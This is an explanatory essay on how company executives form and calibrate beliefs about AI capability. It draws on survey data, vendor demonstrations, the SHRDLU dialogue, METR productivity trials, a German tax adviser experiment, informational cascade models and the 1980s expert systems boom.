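# How executives form beliefs about AI capability, and what the expert systems boom of the 1980s shows

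## What executives believe about AI, and what it means for a belief to be calibrated

Company executives decide how much their firms spend on artificial intelligence (AI), which work to hand over to it, and whether to hire or dismiss people because of it. Few build or test AI systems themselves. They learn about the technology from vendors' demonstrations, what other firms do, consultants, the business press, and investors who ask what the company is doing about it. Economists and management researchers have studied how beliefs spread by these routes. The present corporate rush into AI can also be compared with an earlier one. In the 1980s companies bought and built expert systems, programs that applied human specialists' rules of thumb. The term "expert system" largely fell out of use in the 1990s.

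Executives have to commit money, and sometimes jobs, before their firms have results of their own. For *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 700 corporate executives, most of them in finance. Nearly 60% of their firms had invested in AI in 2025, and more than 80% expected to do so in 2026. In April and May 2026, the research firm Gartner surveyed 203 chief executives and other senior executives. It found that 44% struggled to show stakeholders a financial return from AI, while 75% planned to spend more on technology (Gibson, 2026, *AI is key to growth, but CEOs struggle to demonstrate financial returns*).

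Executives also seem to make decisions about jobs before AI has produced results, though how often is unclear. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance*, concluded from a survey of executives that firms were cutting staff because of what AI might soon do. The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that, in anticipation of AI, 39% of the 1,006 respondents had made low to moderate cuts, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. The Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026) reports that only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

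These figures need some care because Davenport and Srinivasan founded that institute, which advises companies on getting value from AI, and other surveys found far fewer cuts. In *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, McKinsey's summary of its 2026 survey, 14% of respondents reported that AI had reduced their workforce over the past year. Baslandze and colleagues found an average effect on headcount close to zero. The questions differ, and some firms may give AI as the reason for cuts they would have made anyway. Hoque, Davenport and Scade write in *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* that AI-driven layoffs have often failed to deliver the expected returns and that some employers have reversed course.

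### Four beliefs in one

An executive who announces that "AI will transform our business" is expressing at least four beliefs. The first is a capability belief, about what an AI system can do, such as read a contract and list the unusual clauses. The second is an own-firm expectation, a forecast of what AI will do to productivity, output or employment at the executive's firm. The third is about when this will happen. The fourth is about what rivals are gaining, and it alone can drive spending, because an executive who doubts the technology may still buy it for fear of falling behind.

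Each kind of belief requires different evidence. In an afternoon, a manager can check a belief about what AI can do, using the firm's own documents. Expectations about AI's effect on the firm depend on how the firm organises its work, who must approve what, and whether customers want more of the product. Outsiders can mostly only guess at what a rival has gained.

Suppose the chief executive of a car insurer with 60 claims clerks watches an AI system write a sound assessment of a claim in one minute. The executive correctly concludes that AI can write claim assessments, and budgets for half as many clerks. But each clerk spends only 8 hours of a 40-hour week writing assessments, and the rest telephoning garages, chasing documents and arguing with policyholders. With the AI system, writing and checking the assessments takes 2 hours. That saves 6 hours in 40, or 15%, which is the work of nine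 clerks, while the budget assumed thirty. Connecting the system to the old claims database takes eighteen months, so there is no saving in the first year. A competitor's job cuts had also alarmed the board, but it turns out that the competitor made them because it had lost a large contract, not because of AI. The executive was right about what the technology could do, but wrong about how much work it would save, how soon it would save it, and why the competitor had cut jobs.

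An experiment with real employers found something like this separation. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) asked German tax advisers, most of them in small firms, what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations a computer could already do. They then showed a random three-quarters of the respondents some or all of the estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, which range from 57% for auditors to 100% for tax clerks. Respondents who saw all four estimates raised their own by 9 to 13 percentage points on average. That shift in capability belief raised expected revenue growth by 1.6 points and expected profit growth by 2.6 points. It had no detectable effect on plans to hire or dismiss staff, and the firms' job advertisements did not change either.

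The reasons come from the tax business itself. A government fee schedule fixes the price of many tax services and qualified clerks are scarce, so when clerks work faster, firms serve more clients. Respondents also wrote that clients want a person to talk to. An executive in another industry who held the same belief about AI capability might reasonably plan layoffs.

The German result also suggests that executives don't always overrate AI. About 89% of respondents gave an estimate for auditors below the institute's figure, and over 99% did so for tax clerks. The tax clerk result is less striking than it looks, because the benchmark was 100% and any lower answer counted as an underestimate. The benchmark is also an expert judgement of what is technically feasible, not an observation of a tax office running without clerks.

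### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between forecasts and outcomes, judged over many forecasts because a single one can come true by luck. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. When they forecast quantities, their errors (outcome minus forecast) average about zero. When they give ranges with an 80% chance of containing the outcome, about 80% of those ranges contain it.

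Calibration is useful, but it isn't enough to choose between projects. Suppose one AI project in five pays off, and a manager who knows this gives every proposal a 20% chance. The manager is perfectly calibrated, but these estimates give no reason to fund one proposal over another.

Being right on average is more modest still, as a small example shows. A hundred firms forecast how much AI will raise their productivity over the next year, and the mean forecast is 2%. A year later 80 firms report no gain and 20 report a gain of 10%. The mean outcome is

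(80 × 0% + 20 × 10%) / 100 = 2%,

so the average forecast was exactly right, and four firms in five gained nothing. If every firm had forecast 2%, every firm was wrong, 80 of them by 2 points in one direction and 20 by 8 points in the other. If each had also put the chance of at least some gain at 90%, those probabilities were very badly calibrated, because only 20% of the firms had any. A firm with no way of telling which group it would join should have forecast a one-in-five chance of a 10% gain and otherwise nothing. That forecast has the same mean of 2%, but it is a much worse basis for dismissing staff in advance.

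Executives' stock market forecasts show much the same pattern. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts between 2001 and 2011, mostly from chief financial officers of American companies. Each respondent predicted the coming year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, and gave a low and a high figure meant to contain the actual return with 80% probability. The actual return fell within that range 36% of the time. The study distinguishes two faults often lumped together as overconfidence: optimism, where the central forecast is too high, and overprecision, where the range around it is too narrow.

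These executives gave ranges that were too narrow, an error called overprecision. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) extended the data to 14,800 forecasts and found that the mean forecast and the mean outcome were both 5.0%. Yet the executives' 80% ranges contained the outcome only 31.5% of the time. The ranges were 14.3 percentage points wide on average, while returns since 1950 suggested a width of about 40.

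Everyone who answers in the same quarter is forecasting the same number, so the 14,800 forecasts from 64 quarterly surveys provide far fewer than 14,800 independent tests. In early 2008, for example, all 280 respondents missed together. The comparison with past returns is more reliable, because any respondent could have looked those returns up.

One finding suggests that such executives would do no better with AI. Ben-David and colleagues report that the executives who were overprecise about the market were also overprecise about the returns on their own firms' projects. Practice did not cure the overprecision either, even though stock market forecasts get about as good feedback as possible, a single public number after a year. Boutros and colleagues found that after a miss, an executive widened the next range by about 2 points, from a starting width of around 12, and that the widening had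 stopped by the ninth miss.

### Why experience with AI teaches slowly

An executive who forecasts a gain from AI gets no such number, partly because results come late. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues estimated that AI added 1.8% to output per worker in 2025. The gain was much smaller when the researchers calculated it from the changes in revenue and employment that the same firms attributed to AI. They suggest that revenue will follow with a delay, and that some improvements in quality do not yet show up in sales. But one of them, John Graham of Duke University, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity executives see today is more a wish than a realised fact. An executive cannot tell from one year's accounts whether the gains are delayed, in which case the gap will close by itself, or mostly wished for, in which case it may not. *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of almost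 6,000 executives by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), also found executives waiting for results. Most of their firms had seen no effect so far, but they forecast sizeable effects within three years.

Gains are also hard to attribute to AI. A firm will probably change its prices, lose some staff and launch a product in the same year it introduces AI, so isolating AI's share requires knowing how the year would have gone without it. In the Return on AI Institute survey, 44% of executives said generative AI, which produces text, images or code, was the type of AI whose return on investment is hardest to measure.

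Personal experience is a poor substitute for that measurement. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the McKinsey survey, found that 80% of respondents who used AI at work thought it had made them more productive, while only 37% of respondents said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit. Both can be true, because an hour that one employee saves becomes profit only if the firm uses it to sell more or pays for one fewer hour of work.

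Companies publicise their successes, and researchers often start from them, which skews the results that other firms see. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center examined 22 applications of generative AI through thirty interviews with executives. The author chose applications that the executives believed had helped the business, and did not discuss what they had cost or saved. That was sensible for understanding what firms were doing, but a reader who took the 22 cases as a representative sample of AI projects would conclude that AI projects work.

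Executives' forecasts about AI can occasionally be checked against outcomes. In 2025, 32% of respondents to the McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations within a year. In 2026, 14% reported a reduction, and the share expecting cuts in the following year rose to 39%. This is only a rough test of calibration, because respondents gave a direction without a probability and the two surveys may not have reached the same people. The higher figure is not obviously unreasonable, since AI systems had improved a good deal between the surveys, but there is little sign that the first miss made respondents more cautious.

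### A case with a known ending

Because this feedback is so slow, it helps to look at a case whose outcome is already known, the expert systems boom of the 1980s. An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules, drawn from human experts, to problems in a narrow field. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) thought that this narrowness was often the reason a system succeeded. A bank's system might have two rules, "if the applicant has missed two payments this year, then the risk is high" and "if the risk is high and the loan exceeds $50,000, then refer it to a senior officer". A separate part of the program, the inference engine, compares the rules with the facts of a case. If an applicant with two missed payments wants $80,000, it applies the first rule and adds "the risk is high" to the facts. The second rule then applies, and the loan is referred to a senior officer.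 A specialist called a knowledge engineer interviewed the experts, watched them solve real cases because people are not always good at describing what they do, and wrote the rules in a form the program could use. A company could also buy a shell, an expert system without rules, and add its own.

The expert systems boom is a useful comparison because executives then faced much the same problem as executives now. They had to judge a new kind of AI from demonstrations and a few celebrated successes, such as XCON, the program Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computer orders, and we can now find out what became of their investments. This record also shows that an executive could be right about one of the four beliefs and wrong about another. Bobrow and colleagues, who were already complaining in 1986 of "unrealistic expectations about the state of the art", describe a prototype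 at Xerox for diagnosing faults in a computer disk unit. Repairs to the unit were taking up 30 to 50% of the repair group's resources, so the case for the system looked strong. Three months into the work the project paused, and by the time it resumed Xerox no longer needed the prototype, however well it might have worked, because the company had replaced the unit with one whose single circuit board a technician could simply swap.

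However, one case is not enough to estimate how likely the current wave of AI is to disappoint. That would require a reference class, a set of past cases chosen without regard to how they ended. People compare AI to expert systems partly because enthusiasm for expert systems faded. Someone who chose the office spreadsheet, which spread in the same decade and stayed in use, would draw a different lesson. The technology also differs, since people wrote an expert system's rules by hand, whereas current AI systems learn from data. The 1980s can still show how executives came to hold a mistaken belief, which of the four it was, and how long they took to notice.

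## What demonstrations and first-hand use teach an executive

Most executives first see an AI system in a demonstration, usually given by someone who wants to sell them something. The vendor picks the task and probably already knows how the system handles it. If the system failed in an earlier test, the audience sees a different task or a recording of a better attempt. The output may be genuine, but it is a selected sample of what the system does.

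Suppose a tool completes a certain task with probability p, and one attempt has no influence on the next. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.6 and n = 5, this comes to 1 − 0.4^5, or 99%. A vendor who needs one good recording will almost certainly get it within five attempts, even though the tool would fail on 40% of the buyer's cases. If the tool worked only 30% of the time, the vendor would still have an 83% chance of getting a good recording.

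How far should a successful demonstration change the buyer's mind? Say the buyer thinks it equally likely that the tool is a strong one, which succeeds 90% of the time, or a weak one, which succeeds 30% of the time. If the buyer watches a single attempt that nobody has selected, and it succeeds, the probability that the tool is strong rises from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

Now suppose the vendor made five attempts in private and shows the buyer a success. A strong tool would almost certainly have produced one, but a weak tool would have done so 83% of the time, so the buyer learns little:

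0.99999 / (0.99999 + 0.83193) ≈ 55%.

The two performances could look identical. A buyer who thinks it's as likely as not that the vendor selected the attempt should arrive at an estimate of about 63%.

A session in which the buyer sees the tool make a mistake will impress the board less than a flawless video, but it can be much better evidence. If the buyer watches five unselected attempts and four succeed, the probability that the tool is strong is 92%.

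More attempts don't help an executive judge a tool if the vendor chooses the task. A tool that reads typed invoices perfectly but can't read handwritten ones will pass any number of live demonstrations on typed invoices.

Demonstrations also tend to be short, while the work a firm wants done is often long. If a job has ten steps, each step works 95% of the time, and one failure spoils the result, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). For the job to succeed 90% of the time, each step must work about 99% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and nobody fixes them. If the system or a colleague catches and fixes half the errors as they occur, each step effectively works 97.5% of the time, and the job succeeds about 78% of the time. An executive who has seen one impressive step therefore needs to ask what happens when a step goes wrong.

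### SHRDLU's dialogue

One of the most famous demonstrations in AI was a printed conversation with SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A user typed questions and commands in English about coloured blocks and pyramids on an imaginary table, and the program moved the blocks on a screen and typed its replies. In the published dialogue, SHRDLU worked out what the word "it" referred to, asked which pyramid the user meant, and explained why it had moved a block. *Cognitive Psychology* devoted a whole issue to Winograd's thesis in 1972. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, anyone studying AI in the following decades was likely to read an extract from the dialogue.

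In the *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd said that he had "very carefully worked through" the dialogue, line by line. The program would probably have handled a new question that resembled one in the script. But he had never tried to make it good enough for other people to use, and nobody was pressing him to. He said the pressure was for "something you could demo", and he thought AI had suffered a lot from that.

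In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), Winograd said that no real robot arm was ever connected to his work, though a reader of the dialogue might have supposed one was. Other people in the same laboratory were building robots that moved real blocks around a tabletop.

The program did answer the questions in the dialogue, so the demonstration wasn't fraudulent, but readers inferred too much from it. Winograd had written a separate subroutine for each verb, and the subroutines worked because the world of blocks was so simple. It was still natural to expect that SHRDLU could learn to discuss the weather or a train timetable, since a person who can discuss blocks that fluently can discuss those too. Specialists made this mistake as well. Communications of the ACM quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who wrote that researchers had hoped SHRDLU's techniques would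 lead to more general language systems, and that this hope "was not realized". An executive with half an hour and no access to the code was unlikely to judge the program more accurately than the specialists had.

### When a benchmark or a live trial says more

Current AI systems answer unscripted questions on almost any subject, so a buyer today can try a question of their own, which most readers of SHRDLU's dialogue could not do. The alternatives to a staged demonstration are a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method) and a live trial on the firm's own work.

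A benchmark score is a better guide than a demonstration to how often a system succeeds, because it includes the failures. It also lets a buyer compare two systems on the same tasks. But METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, notes that scores may overstate how well a system performs in ordinary use, and that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. An insurer can learn something about a system's ability to review contracts from a benchmark, but perhaps not much about how it would handle the insurer's own contracts, with their missing pages and handwritten amendments.

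A live trial can include those. To get the benefit, the buyer has to choose the cases before the vendor sees them, decide in advance what counts as success, and count every result. The trial can be small. If a tool succeeds on 12 of 20 cases drawn at random from the firm's files, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 39% to 78%. That range is wide, but it makes a true rate of 30% or 90% unlikely, which selected successes could not do, however many there were.

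A staged demonstration can still disprove an executive's belief that no AI system can do a task at all. One genuine success is enough, however many failures came before it. But it is little evidence of how often the system succeeds, and no evidence of whether staff would work faster with it.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Testing whether AI speeds up work is harder than testing whether it succeeds, because someone has to find out how long the same work takes without AI. In METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced software developers supplied 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor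 Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Although they were skilled and were judging work they had just done, they mistook a slowdown for a speedup. If a manager had asked them whether the tools were worth paying for, they would have said yes.

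The result is now mainly of historical interest as a measurement of AI, because the tools date from February to June 2025. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new, had supplied more than 800 tasks. A negative figure in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Tools from | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
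|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR regards even the central estimates as weak evidence, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

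METR's second trial was biased in the opposite direction from a vendor's staged demonstration, which leaves out the tool's failures. The trial left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR concluded that the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than they had been a year before. A firm that runs its own comparison may well have the same problem if its keenest users refuse to spend a month in the group without AI.

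Later evidence also suggests large gains for some developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had three AI models estimate how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced changes estimated to need more than 24 hours of work. But these engineers work at a leading AI company, and code that would take an hour to write without AI isn't always worth what an engineer is paid for an hour.

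METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but matters little to the project. An executive who hears "three times faster" and budgets for a third of the staff is confusing speed with value.

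Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents answered tenfold or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect public output from two of the seven, and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

The 2025 trial is useful mainly as evidence of how badly people can judge their own speed, although METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with measurements of the same quantity for the same people. It would be wrong to cite the trial today as evidence that AI slows programmers down. The tools are now better, and it is unclear whether users still misjudge the gain by as much.

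### When a bad first trial outlives the tool

Most of the errors so far have made AI look better than it is. An early disappointment can make it look worse than it is, and that mistake may last longer.

Firms that learn only from their own experience tend to discover when they have overrated a tool, but they can underrate one indefinitely. Suppose many firms each try a tool on five tasks, and the tool succeeds 60% of the time. By chance alone, about 9% of the firms will see it succeed once or not at all, and they will probably drop it. Others will see it succeed all five times, buy it, and learn through daily use that it is less reliable than they thought. The firms that dropped the tool get no such correction because they no longer use it.

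This problem gets worse as the technology improves. A manager who tested an AI system fairly in spring 2025 may have correctly found that it failed on most of the firm's cases, but by late 2026 the firm would be buying a different system, often from the same vendor and under a similar name. The old result is still some evidence, since a task that one model failed may also be hard for its successor, but it deserves less weight with each new release. METR also measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, which has been growing rapidly.

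METR's own staff, who reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the 2026 survey, may illustrate the difficulty. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have given one old result too much weight. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation but cannot rule out the second. Its staff may also do work that AI helps with less.

Winograd's later views show that justified doubts can also go too far. By 2000 he had long been out of AI research, partly because he no longer believed that thinking works like the symbol-handling programs of his youth. He told Vendelø that the field still lacked the basic science it needed, and that this would come from biology rather than more work on computers. He was right to doubt the methods behind SHRDLU. But he expected more data and computing power to produce useful applications such as dictation, not a machine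 that thinks like a person, and they have since produced systems that converse freely.

The easiest way for a firm to keep its opinion from going out of date is to save its 20 test cases and its definition of success. It can then repeat the test on each major new model in an afternoon and see whether the results have changed.

### Giving employers a number

Executives also learn about AI from published estimates, without seeing any system at work. The German experiment with tax advisers tested how such estimates affect their beliefs and plans. Brüll and colleagues sent their survey to more than 80,000 email addresses from the official register between November 2024 and April 2025. After they removed retired people and others outside the target group, 1,736 usable responses remained. The average respondent was 51 years old, and the median firm had nine employees.

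Participants in all four groups first gave their own estimates for the four occupations. The control group then saw a chart of only their own answers. The other three groups also saw the official estimates for the two lower-skilled occupations, the two higher-skilled ones, or all four. Everyone then gave a fresh estimate on a new screen and could not go back. The table shows the results, and its last two columns give the effects of seeing all four official estimates.

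| Occupation | Official estimate | Respondents who started below it | Average rise in belief | Resulting rise in expected growth of revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points | 7.3 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points | 5.8 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points | 3.6 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points | 4.1 points |

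Almost all the respondents were tax advisers, and they changed their beliefs least about their own occupation. They may have known things about the job that the official estimate missed, or they may have been reluctant to believe that a computer could do it. The results fit either explanation.

Respondents who saw figures only for advisers and auditors also raised their estimates for clerks and assistants. This is reasonable up to a point, because the jobs overlap. But SHRDLU's readers made the same kind of inference when they went from what a machine could do in one setting to what it could probably do in a similar one.

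The new beliefs also affected firms' plans. The share planning to adopt AI rose by 9.4 percentage points, from about 71%, and the share planning further training rose by about 5 points, from 76%. The 1.6-point rise in expected revenue growth was modest compared with the control group's average of 12.2%, and expected wage growth rose by only 0.3 points.

Respondents' hiring and dismissal plans for the next three years did not change. The researchers also found no clear change in job advertisements, but the estimate is imprecise. Only 1.3% of firms would normally have posted a vacancy in the months they tracked, April to August 2025, and the confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.19 to +0.50 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with a fall of about 15% in the share of firms advertising, or a rise of nearly 40%.

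There are other reasons not to apply the findings to large companies. The law reserves some filings for licensed advisers, which gives these firms a protection from software that few others have. Only about 2% of the addresses produced a usable response. Respondents gave their new estimates minutes after seeing the official ones, and some may have moved towards the figure on the screen without being convinced by it. The official estimates also count tasks without weighting them by time, so "62% of tasks" could mean much more or much less than 62% of a working week. Much of the 100% for clerks comes from ordinary accounting software that existed before generative AI.

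In a broader study, *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff gave randomly chosen German firms information about documented productivity gains from AI and about how many firms in their industry had adopted it. The information raised survey respondents' estimates of what AI could do for productivity but did not make them more certain of those estimates, which seems a sensible response to evidence from other people's firms. Where the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, firms given the information were also more likely to have adopted AI a year later.

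### Do executives who use AI expect more from it?

The evidence from 2026 is too thin to say whether an executive who uses AI every day forecasts its effects better than one who has only watched demonstrations. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how much they used AI themselves, which came to about an hour and a half a week, and what they expected it to do for their firms. But the researchers related those expectations to features of the firm, such as its size and wages, and not to the executive's own use.

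The METR survey comes closer, though only 48 of its respondents were founders or managers. People who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains. Practice may make people better with the tools, but it is equally possible that those who gain most use AI most, or that enthusiasts use it more and exaggerate its benefits. The German tax advisers who already used AI regularly responded to the official estimates by planning fewer dismissals and fewer new hires, while the others barely changed their staffing plans. Experience with AI seems to have made the estimates more relevant to staffing, but it didn't simply make employers want fewer people.

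Even an executive who uses AI frequently tends to try it on an unrepresentative set of tasks. A chief executive might use it to summarise reports and draft speeches, and can judge the results at a glance. The firm's claims clerks or maintenance engineers work with old databases and incomplete records, and may not discover a mistake for weeks. An executive who wants to know whether AI can do that work would learn more from watching a clerk use it for an afternoon than from another year of drafting speeches with it.

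## How firms copy one another under uncertainty

An executive who has no good way to test an AI tool can still see whether other firms have bought it. Their purchases look like evidence, because a firm has presumably examined a tool before spending money on it. But if five competitors have bought the tool, it may be that only one tested it and the other four copied. Theories of imitation differ on what firms copy and why, so they also differ in their predictions of when a mistaken enthusiasm will end.

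### Following the firms ahead in the queue

In an informational cascade, each person sets aside private evidence and makes the same choice as those who chose earlier. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that this can happen even when people reason perfectly and have no wish to conform. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model of herd behaviour the same year.

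Suppose firms decide one after another whether to buy an AI tool. The tool is either good or worthless, and at the start everyone thinks the two equally likely. Buying makes sense if the chance that the tool is good exceeds 50%. Each firm runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each firm can also see whether earlier firms bought the tool, but not what their tests showed. If a firm puts the chance that the tool is good at exactly 50%, it tosses a coin.

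If the tool is worthless, the first firm buys 30% of the time, because it has only its own test to rely on. The second firm can infer the result of that test from the first firm's decision. If the first firm bought and the second firm's test is favourable, the second firm buys too. If its test is unfavourable, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin. After a purchase, the second firm therefore buys with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. After a refusal, it buys only if its test is favourable and the coin toss favours buying, which has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%.

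| First firm | Second firm | Probability if the tool is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Buys | Buys | 0.30 × 0.65 = 19.5% |
| Buys | Declines | 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5% |
| Declines | Buys | 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5% |
| Declines | Declines | 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% |

Consider a third firm that sees two buyers and gets an unfavourable result from its own test. By symmetry, a good tool would have produced two purchases 59.5% of the time, against 19.5% for a worthless one. A good tool fails the third firm's test 30% of the time and a worthless one fails it 70% of the time. The probability that the tool is good is therefore

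(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 57%.

So the third firm buys despite its own evidence. It would also have bought after a favourable test, so the fourth firm learns nothing from its purchase. The fourth firm is therefore in the same position as the third and also buys, as does every firm after it.

If the first two firms disagree, which happens 21% of the time, the third firm is in the same position as the first. Since this can happen repeatedly, the chance that the firms eventually settle on buying the worthless tool is 0.195 / (1 − 0.21), or about 25%, and the chance that they correctly settle on declining it is about 75%.

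Watching other firms helped little, since a firm that relied only on its own test would have been right 70% of the time. If the firms had shared their test results instead, the majority result would have been right 92% of the time with 11 tests and almost always with 101. The firms had the information between them, but a purchase doesn't show whether the buyer relied on a test or copied another firm. When an executive hears that a hundred competitors use a tool, all of their purchases may rest on two tests and a coin toss.

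Cascades in which firms reject a tool are just as likely, and they keep firms from adopting good tools. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that such a cascade may have delayed the spread of hybrid corn in Iowa, where farmers took nine years on average to adopt it after first hearing of it. But the study they rely on covers 1928 to 1941, and during the Depression farmers had other reasons to put off buying expensive seed.

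An industry can be wrong more often when the first firm to decide is better informed than the others. Suppose the first firm's test is right 71% of the time, everyone else's is right 70% of the time, and all the firms know this. The second firm and all later ones then follow the first, whatever their own tests show. The industry relies on one test and is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 25% when the firms were equally well informed. If the first firm were slightly worse informed than the others, the second firm would use its own test and later firms would have two results to learn from.

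### How a little evidence can break a cascade

A cascade rests on little information however many firms have joined it, so weak evidence can break it. Suppose 500 firms have bought the tool. Only the first two purchases contained any information, and they put the chance that the tool is good at 75%. Someone then publishes an unfavourable trial of a kind that is right only 65% of the time, which makes it weaker evidence than any one firm's private test. The trial lowers the chance to 62%. A firm whose own test is also unfavourable now puts the chance at 41% and declines to buy. Firms are using their own evidence again, so their decisions once more give other firms information.

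A few public results can therefore make firms much more likely to choose correctly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that if private tests were right 75% of the time and nobody published anything, a thousand firms would settle on the right choice 81% of the time. If ten results were published on average along the way, each no more accurate than a private test, the firms would settle on the right choice 98% of the time. Publishing weak evidence before any firm has decided is riskier. It can sway the first firm so much that its choice reveals little about its own test, which leaves later firms worse off.

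The same economists describe a village in New Mexico where 84 growers could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. None used it in 1945, 60% did in 1947, and only 3% did in 1949, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. This may have been a mistaken cascade that reversed, as the economists suggest, but ordinary experience explains the reversal at least as well. Every household could see the higher yield at harvest and then judge the taste for itself when it ate the corn.

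The model also gives firms only two options, to buy or not to buy. When firms can choose how much to buy and others can see the amount, their choices reveal more, and the group generally reaches the right answer. A competitor that licenses a tool for 50,000 employees has probably learned something that a competitor with 50 licences has not. But outsiders usually have to rely on what the competitor announces. *Caught up in the AI rat race* notes that the American securities regulator has warned companies against overstating their AI investments, and that competition may also tempt companies to understate them to protect their secrets.

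### Bandwagons that survive bad news

Firms don't always stop buying a useless technology soon after the first bad results come out, as they would if cascades alone explained adoption. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* (Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, 1999) gives the example of quality circles, groups of employees who met to solve production problems. They spread widely through American firms in the 1980s, although their value was doubtful at best.

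Their explanation extends a model they published in 1993. Each firm first forecasts its own profit or loss from adopting an innovation. Each adoption adds pressure on the other firms, and a firm that expects a loss adopts once the pressure exceeds the size of that loss, which is its threshold. How much pressure each adoption adds depends on ambiguity, meaning how hard it is to tell what the innovation is worth.

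Suppose one firm expects to gain $10,000 from an AI tool, and five others expect to lose $15,000, $35,000, $50,000, $70,000 and $150,000. Each adoption puts pressure on the remaining firms that offsets $20,000 of expected loss. The first firm adopts on its own forecast. The resulting pressure outweighs the second firm's expected loss, so it adopts too, which raises the pressure to $40,000 and brings in the third. The bandwagon continues until five firms have adopted, four of which expected to lose money. The sixth doesn't adopt, because $100,000 of pressure is less than its expected loss. If the second firm had expected to lose $25,000 instead of $15,000, the bandwagon would have stopped after one firm. An observer who saw five adopters in one industry and one in another might look for a deep difference between the industries, even though they differed only by $10,000 in one firm's forecast.

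When one firm adopts a technology, another may follow because it thinks the adopter knows something, as in a cascade, because it fears that a rival will pull ahead, or because it worries about looking odd. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell coined the term mimetic isomorphism for copying in which firms that are unsure what to do adopt whatever is common among their peers, because it makes them look legitimate and spares them some uncertainty. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026), a simulation study of firms, contrasts this with copying peers who are visibly succeeding. A firm that copies for legitimacy doesn't need to believe that the technology works. Its chief executive might buy an AI system and mention it in presentations while privately expecting little from it.

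Rosenkopf and Abrahamson cite several cases in which early adopters of a practice had a problem to solve and later ones adopted it for some other reason. For example, from the 1940s to the 1960s, companies with many different product lines were more likely than others to reorganise into separate divisions, a structure that suited their problems. After that, they were no more likely than others to do so.

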